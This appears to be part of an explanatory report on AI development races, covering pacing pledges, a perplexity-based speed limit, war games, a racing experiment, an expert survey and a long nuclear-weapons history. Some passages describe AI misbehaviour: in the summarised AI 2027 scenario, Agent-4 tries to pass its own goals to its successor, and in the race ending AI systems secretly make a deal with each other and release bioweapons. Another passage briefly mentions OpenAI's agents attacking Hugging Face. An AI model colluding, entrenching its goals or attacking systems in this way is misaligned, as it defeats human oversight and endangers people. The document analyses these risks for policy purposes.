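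One objection to Anthropic leading by example is that this works best if it is at the front, and staying there speeds up everyone else. Amodei admits this tension. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. He also reports that the developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

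Such secrecy makes pacing harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back safely if they find out quickly when a rival cheats, but an evaluator who can't see a company's newest research may discover the cheating late. The companies restrict access mainly because of competition, which is also why evaluators are needed.

Competition law could also hinder agreements between rivals to hold back their products, because such agreements can look like a cartel. Critics called the chief executives' informal agreement a cartel, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. By November, lawyers were advising on the problem, including Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A limit set by a government would largely avoid the antitrust risk.

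On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no limit on the speed of development, so under Gan's model developers would use part of any safety gain to develop AI faster.

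### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

Developers need a way to measure the speed of AI progress before they can agree to limit it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, in material it hasn't seen, with lower scores being better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

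The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After an upgrade, a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to go beyond a certain score until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

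Such a limit might take effect soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Pachocki doubts that safety research will keep up with the fastest progress AI could make possible, so developers who accepted his limit would probably have to wait at some point.

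This would be pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, but perplexity may be a poor measure for comparing companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and that perplexity may miss improvements made in later training. A developer could then stay within the limit and still make its system much more capable. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) has doubts about the metric but thinks a limit based on it would work much better than a limit on compute alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

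Pachocki admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, which made it a real concession. Publication could also backfire, since Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous. No other large developer's scores were available when Hindustan Times reported on the proposal.

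### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, and let evaluators work inside the company. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

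Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, a waiting developer still using the old model works at two-thirds of the new speed and so loses a third of the waiting time. A 14-day wait then sets it back less than five days per model, while a wait of 60 to 90 days sets it back 20 to 30.

A short wait would matter more in a very fast takeoff. If a model could otherwise design its successor in a week, even 14 days would slow development considerably. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day period, and that it will extend the six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Six weeks is only about a ninth of the shortest delay he recommended in September.

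Amodei's estimate suggests that Anthropic has no large lead. If so, it has done more than its own policy requires. But its steps are small compared with those Amodei thinks everyone should take, as Gan's model would predict for a developer whose rivals haven't agreed to slow down.

### Releases from October to December

The developers kept releasing products after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. On 7 October Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which it said cost about 75% less to run than the previous version, and OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. Google announced a workplace agent the next day. These releases are consistent with Amodei's essay, which was about how fast companies make AI more capable, because a company can sell cheaper versions of existing technology without speeding that up.

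The November releases matter more because they show clearly that the calls for restraint hadn't stopped the frontier from advancing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz was calling the latest frontier model in early December, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was also in use. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, although by 30 November it had paused the general release of new frontier models. The release dates don't show whether the industry would have gone faster without the pauses.

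### The prospects for a binding limit

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics think they are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

The November elections improved the chances of some kind of AI law. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down. Republican senators including Josh Hawley have also pushed for action, so a bill could plausibly get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

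But Trump strongly opposes both pacing and binding regulation, and he can veto any bill. Overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a speed limit, an override would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

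## Simulated races and expert judgment

No developer has yet had to choose between speed and safety while close to building a human-level system. People have faced that choice in tabletop games and in at least one online game played for money. Experts have also estimated how much harm racing could do.

### War games

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game, played with cards and dice, in which players act as leaders of governments, including the United States and China, and executives of companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Academics have been developing the game since 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes lessons from 30 events with an early version.

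In 2024 the developers published another paper, drawing on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning that the companies generally race each other, "with firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally".

This pattern shows how a race could mislead a government. An official who hears executives talk about safety may decide that rules are unnecessary, while the executives put their resources into capability. Real officials could make the same mistake because developers publish few figures on their safety effort. Officials would learn more from figures they could check than from assurances.

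But we can't infer from "generally" and "often" how likely a real race is. The organisers of a war game decide how many resources safety work takes, how large the prize is and how likely a dice roll is to cause disaster. If safety work took fewer resources, players would probably do more of it. Even an exact count of how many of the 43 games ended in disaster would therefore depend heavily on the rules. The 2019 paper also lists education and promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI" among the uses of role play, and a game can teach people about the dangers of racing without measuring them.

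The AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation whose 75% risk figure Gan uses, runs its own tabletop exercises. Participants play AI companies, governments and the safety community. One participant plays the AI systems, whose goals are drawn at random and may be hostile to people.

One participant described two of these exercises. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AI systems won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games can't establish that, but they suggest that a pause may depend on whether the governments that want it can make the others stop.

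### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its best-known scenario, in April 2025. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose argument about gradual takeoff appeared earlier, and his co-authors presented it as a best guess and didn't recommend either of its two endings.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their most capable system, Agent-4, has goals of its own. An oversight committee must decide whether to keep using it while DeepCent is close behind.

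In the race ending, the committee carries on. The United States and China both build up advanced weapons, and in 2029 they reach what looks like a peace agreement, but their AI systems have made the deal with each other. The joint system these AIs create, Consensus-1, inherits the distorted goals of both. Robots come to dominate the economy. In 2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone.

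In the slowdown ending, the committee decides to slow down because of public pressure and worries about Agent-4. OpenBrain restricts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in outside researchers, who discover that Agent-4 has been trying to give the next model its own goals. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds replacements that are less capable but easier to understand. Meanwhile, the American government transfers computing resources from weaker companies to OpenBrain to keep it ahead. Countries eventually join a federal world government.

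These endings aren't evidence of whether slowing down would work, because the authors chose what would happen. They do show what slowing down would require. OpenBrain has to find convincing evidence in time, and the government has to give it a large enough lead to act on it.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only one month behind. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where complete safety takes 12 months, a one-month lead would leave time for only a twelfth of the precautions. The slowdown ending would be much harder to reach with such a short lead.

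In July 2026 the organisation proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It wants slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Spreading power is almost the opposite of the slowdown ending, in which the government concentrates compute in one company. In Gan's model, adding developers makes an unrestrained race more dangerous, so spreading power would be much safer if the slower pace were already binding.

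Axios also reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. A scenario can affect the race even if its forecast is wrong. A reader in government might conclude that the United States and China both need to slow down, or that the United States must not let China catch up.

### An experiment with a £2 prize

Direct experimental evidence on AI races is scarce. In the most relevant study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 participants completed the experiment.

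In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. The player ahead at the end won £2, and the two split it if they were level.

Each round, players also earned 2p each if both chose Safe and 4p each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 4.8p and the Safe player 1.2p.

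A winner could lose everything earned in the race, as could both players in a tie. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

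| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Choosing Unsafe once against a rival who never does | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 | 56% |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and even in the 90% group it brings only a 10% chance of losing everything. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe, they do much worse than if both had stayed safe, except in the 10% group, where both earn slightly more by racing.

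Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference. They also expected appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles in a separate task, to affect how often people chose Unsafe, but it didn't predict their choices.

People in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results. The three groups also played on different dates and had different mixes of people, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The gap of eight percentage points may not be due to the risk alone.

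Participants didn't seem to calculate carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that, at 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so nobody would ever choose Unsafe. The actual figure of 56% is closer to the 50% expected from coin tosses, and their model fits the data best when it includes a lot of random behaviour.

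The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others, the odds were only 1.3 times as high and the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The smaller figure could be too low, because the pairs were random, so two players who behaved alike had probably influenced each other.

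The evidence is weaker for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being a full step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant, and only in one version of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with leaders somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

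A more basic limitation of the experiment is that every participant had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, it can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-takes-all or when they had little chance of winning. Those experiments are some evidence for the forecast, although they weren't about AI.

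A setback in this game also hurts only the person who took the risk, whereas much of the harm in a real AI race could fall on other people. Participants might have been more careful if their choices could cost a stranger money, or less careful if someone else had to pay. People may also behave quite differently when a company or a country is at stake rather than £2.

Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which supports a moratorium. The researchers reported that their main predictions had failed, which makes it less likely that the funder's views shaped the results.

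### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey on the dangers of AI competition. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

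One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states rushing to build and use AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations added no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

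With no further measures, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, among the highest on the list and level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), or 7% with pragmatic measures.

That is a drop of more than half. For dangerous capabilities, the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12%, a proportionally smaller drop. The experts may think competition is easier to control than the technology itself. But Saeri and colleagues didn't specify any measures, so one expert may have imagined safety audits and another a treaty between the United States and China.

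The survey can't confirm that races reduce safety, because its definition of a race includes an increased risk of unsafe releases. Experts were estimating how much harm would follow. "Catastrophic" also covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths and a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The four big cloud companies now spend $100 billion on data centres and equipment in about six weeks.

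The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who study AI races may be unusually worried about them. When the whole panel chose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the top five. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

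The survey, the experiment and the war game also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Alexander Saeri, the survey's first author, helped write the 2024 paper on Intelligence Rising, and Han is one of the survey's many co-authors, so agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be.

The experts also gave their answers before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the pauses of 2026. The attack might have made them more worried about competition, and the pauses might have reassured some of them that developers can slow down.

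## Historical case: from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War because it feared that Germany would build one first. In 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union tested its own, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon roughly a thousand times as powerful. The hydrogen bomb program is the closest historical parallel to a race from human-level to superhuman AI, because it followed an earlier breakthrough and began before anyone knew how to build the weapon.

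### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that followed, cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Planners originally expected to spend $148 million by 1944. In its peak year, the project took 0.4% of US output and 1% of federal spending. The same share of output today would be about $130 billion. The four big cloud companies plan to invest nearly six times that in 2026, though not all of it in AI.

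Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. More than four-fifths paid for the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them, received only 4%. Nobody knew which way of making the fuel would work best, so the project tried several at once. Two uranium plants using different methods cost about half a billion dollars each. A programme with more time could have tested the methods first and built a plant only for the better one.

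### The fear of a German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that its physicists knew as much as he did. That month, according to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against building a bomb. Its experts thought the work would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers.

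By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this was probably right but wouldn't treat it as final, partly because of reports that Germany had enough raw material. In November 1944, investigators found documents in Strasbourg that convinced Samuel Goudsmit, their scientific leader, that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later observation that this was eight months before the first American test.

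Work on the atomic bomb continued because the United States was still at war with Japan. The bomb had started as a way to deter Hitler but became a weapon to use against a country without one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once he knew that Germany had no bomb.

Unlike the rational firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that their rival had barely started, because they had found another use for the bomb. An AI developer with millions of customers would also have reasons to continue after a rival dropped out.

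### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, asked whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

The fire could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it. Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, calculated that the gas would lose energy too fast. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report. They found that the losses exceeded the gains even with assumptions that favoured ignition. They still wanted more work on the question, because the argument was complicated and they had little experimental data.

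Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would leave the atmosphere intact, and Belfield counts this among the reasons Germany decided not to build a bomb.

The Americans checked for this catastrophe even though they believed they were racing Hitler. But the check barely delayed their work, since a few physicists could do the calculations while everyone else kept working. We can't tell whether they would have accepted a year's delay to settle the question. Some AI safety work can cause delays, because a developer may have to hold back a finished model while testing it.

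### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, but it never gained lasting dominance. One reason is that it had very few bombs at first, about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. They could have destroyed cities, but probably couldn't have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. American leaders also didn't want to start another war. The monopoly gave them less influence than they might have hoped. In 1948, for example, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

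The monopoly was also short. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years and six weeks after the first American test. Belfield attributes the speed to "immense espionage", but the historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union only one or two years, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors.

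The United States was not both able and willing to use its atomic monopoly as a decisive strategic advantage. To do so, it would have had to build many more bombs quickly and then threaten or attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets caught up.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

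The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs before agreeing on inspection. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way of checking whether the Soviet Union was building some. The United States would still have known how to make more after destroying its bombs.

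By the end of 1946 the plan had effectively failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews several explanations, including Boudreaux's argument that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Belfield blames a lack of American interest as well as Stalin's distrust. Stalin had already ordered a large bomb programme, so even a fairer plan might have failed.

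An agreement on AI could run into the same problem. If all developers stopped at their current level, the leader would stay ahead, but if the leader had to wait for the others to catch up, it would be giving up its lead and relying on a promise.

### The decision to build the Super

A hydrogen bomb gets most of its extra power from fusion, which an ordinary atomic bomb sets off. Physicists began working on the idea, which they called the "Super", in 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum, a 1946 conference concluded that the bomb was feasible but didn't estimate its cost or how long it would take to develop, and work progressed slowly until 1949.

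After the Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for a hydrogen bomb effort as large as the Manhattan Project. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos. On 30 October these advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort.

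They wanted more uranium and plutonium, smaller bombs for the battlefield, and research on "boosting" atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel. But they objected to a bomb of unlimited power, which they thought could become "a weapon of genocide". They believed that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

Six members wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test from outside the testing country's borders. The committee had also concluded that nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, so a country that built the weapon secretly and never tested it could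 not rely on it.

The commissioners split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had one. On 31 January 1950 Truman asked three senior advisers whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, according to an essay by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, in The New York Review of Books (1982).

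Secrecy helped narrow the debate. George Kennan, the State Department's senior policy planner, didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he couldn't judge whether they were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The failure of the Baruch Plan had also made officials wary of proposing weaker controls. Bundy found no sign that anyone studied Fermi and Rabi's idea or presented it to Truman as an alternative.

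### The tests of 1951 to 1955

Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to build. Six months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still could not say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or economically sensible. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one too, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

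The table lists the main tests. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Energy released | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | United States | George | 225 kilotons | An experiment in starting fusion with an atomic bomb |
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Full hydrogen bomb, weighing over 50 tons |
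| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb without fusion |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 400 kilotons | Partly fusion, with no way to reach many megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft |

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was three years if measured from Mike to RDS-37, or 20 months if measured between the first hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Both are shorter than the four-year lead in atomic bombs, so the crash programme kept the United States ahead but didn't widen its lead.

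Production cost much more than the design work. The Atomic Energy Commission's yearly spending rose from about half a billion dollars in 1950 to nearly $2 billion in 1954. The 1954 figure was roughly 0.5% of US output, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak share. Estimates of the American stockpile in 1955 range from about 2,400 to 3,057 weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 200.

The Super was only one reason for this growth. The Korean War began in June 1950, and even the scientists who opposed the Super had wanted more production. The new plants could also supply ordinary atomic bombs, which made it easier to justify building them before anyone knew whether the Super would work. Similarly, an AI developer can use its data centres either for research or to serve customers.

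### Castle Bravo

Bravo's designers expected it to release about six megatons, but it released 15 because they had misjudged the lithium in its fuel. They knew that one form, lithium-6, would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, to contribute very little. But fast neutrons in the explosion broke up the lithium-7 as well, producing much more tritium than the designers had planned for.

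Fallout landed on about 240 people in the Marshall Islands, as well as 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American forces took two to three days to evacuate the islanders. Many of those from Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, had radiation burns, and many later developed thyroid disease.

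A programme with no rival could also have made the scientific error about lithium-7, but haste may have made it harder to catch. Designers began work on Bravo before Mike had exploded, and more laboratory measurements might have revealed how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons.

A few hours before the test, forecasters reported that winds at some altitudes were blowing towards Rongelap, but the commanders went ahead without evacuating anyone. In 1946, the navy had evacuated the people of Rongelap before testing much smaller bombs at Bikini. Doing so again, or waiting for better winds, would have protected them even though the scientists were wrong about the yield.

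Waiting would have delayed a large fleet and the rest of the test series, so the commanders were under some time pressure. It is much harder to say how much of that pressure came from rivalry with the Soviet Union. Large operations fall behind schedule even without foreign rivals, and the commanders were also too confident in the predicted yield. They enlarged the danger zone after Bravo but fired the next bomb less than four weeks later.

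*Experiment in Annihilation*, written the same year, claims that the 1952 Mike explosion had already released more than five times the predicted energy. If true, this would have been a clear warning, but it is doubtful because scientists had expected a yield of about that size for years.

### Whether the United States could have waited

Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, argued that the United States would have risked very little by following its scientific advisers. York, a physicist, had been the first director of Livermore, the country's second nuclear weapons laboratory. In his alternative history, the United States holds off on developing the Super but continues fusion research and improves its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union builds a hydrogen bomb anyway.

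In this counterfactual, the United States already has King, a slightly more powerful bomb, when the Soviet Union tests Joe 4 in August 1953. Joe 4 alarms the US government, which starts a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. If the programme takes as long as the real one did, the United States tests its hydrogen bomb in April 1956. York thought the test could have come as early as September 1955, because the United States would have had better computers and results from the boosting tests.

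In what York called the "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the United States would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. A lag of a few months would hardly have mattered, because a country needed years to turn a prototype into a large arsenal and the United States had more factories. York thought the Soviet bomb would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed.

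Strauss had claimed that the Soviet Union might never have given the United States time to catch up. Bundy agreed with York that this was almost certainly wrong, but he thought York's argument failed politically, because a president who had chosen to stay out of the race would have suffered enormous damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through. Bundy concluded that Truman was right on the choice put to him.

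York also assumes in his timetable that a later programme would have found the Teller–Ulam design about as quickly. Teller and Ulam found it during the final calculations for the George test, which was a response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without that work, the idea might have come later. York's case doesn't depend entirely on the date, though, because the atomic stockpile would have deterred the Soviet Union even if the Americans had been a year or two late.

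Truman had to decide without knowing how long the Soviet programme would take, which York knew in hindsight. But the advisers had already made the deterrence argument in 1949, and it didn't depend on how fast the Soviet Union moved. Being second would have harmed the United States much less than Truman's question to his advisers implied.

Bundy himself preferred a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, based on Fermi and Rabi's idea. Each side could have continued its theoretical work and detected violations by the other from abroad. He didn't claim that Stalin would have accepted the ban. He thought the opportunity would end with the first successful test, as the scientist Vannevar Bush warned the government in 1952.

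### How well racers judged their rivals

Belfield compares Szilárd with Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on American nuclear strategy in the late 1950s because he wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Both men feared nuclear weapons but helped speed up a dangerous race against a rival that wasn't racing. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Without it, he speculates, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when countries might have agreed on controls more easily.

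Belfield's lesson is to find out whether there is a race before joining it. He acknowledges that people also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. Some American officials had expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. According to York, most atomic scientists had correctly estimated four or five years, but many officials had forgotten that estimate or never heard it.

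In the race for the hydrogen bomb, the United States faced a real rival, not an imagined one. York found that both the United States and the Soviet Union began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, and Bundy saw no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated. Truman was right that the Soviet Union could build the bomb, although he may have overestimated the consequences of its building one first.

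A racer can also be wrong about a rival and still have acted reasonably. Suppose Szilárd thought losing to Hitler would be 20 times as bad as building an unnecessary bomb. Building a bomb would then make sense if the chance of a German one was above about 5%. Groves kept treating Germany as a possible threat for much the same reason, and only very strong evidence could have changed his mind. Good intelligence about a rival AI project might likewise have little effect on a government that thinks losing would be catastrophic.

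Secrecy makes such evidence harder to get. In the 1930s Szilárd tried to slow the spread of nuclear research by asking physicists not to publish. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Grace's finding that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success and probably contributed to later censorship. An AI developer that stops publishing may slow its rivals, but it also makes it harder for them to tell whether it has stopped racing.

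### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like the American government in 1950, an AI developer may have to spend large sums on the next system before it knows how to build it, and its rival's intentions may influence that decision more than the technical evidence does. But the government paid for the bombs and was the only customer. AI companies depend on sales and investors, so a loss of revenue or investor confidence could slow them down.

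Only two countries were racing for the hydrogen bomb, so a test ban between them would have stopped the race, at least for a while. In AI, an agreement between any two developers would still leave the others free to continue.

Governments could also detect a hydrogen bomb test from thousands of kilometres away, whereas an AI developer can train and use a powerful model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Rivals may see nothing as unmistakable as the Mike test when someone succeeds or breaks an agreement. An AI version of Fermi and Rabi's pledge would therefore need inspectors or some other way to monitor computing.

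A stolen AI model would be much easier to use than stolen bomb designs. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union drawings but not plutonium, which took years to produce. A thief who copied a finished model could run it immediately on chips they already had. This could make leads in AI even shorter than those in nuclear weapons.

The atomic bomb provided the trigger for the hydrogen bomb but couldn't help physicists think of the Teller–Ulam design. A human-level AI system could help design its successor, so a small lead in AI might grow, whereas the American lead in nuclear weapons shrank.

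Superhuman AI may also differ from the hydrogen bomb in what the winner gains. The hydrogen bomb added less to American security than its supporters expected, because atomic bombs could already deter an attack. If superhuman AI couldn't undermine nuclear deterrence either, a country that came second might be as safe as York thought the United States would have been if it had built the hydrogen bomb second.

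A race could make war more likely even if it gave no one a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues discuss concerns that it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Truman's advisers had three months to debate the Super, whereas leaders in a fast takeoff might have only a few weeks to decide whether to continue, while relying on the systems they were worried about.

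## Historical cases: warships, missiles, the Moon and germ weapons

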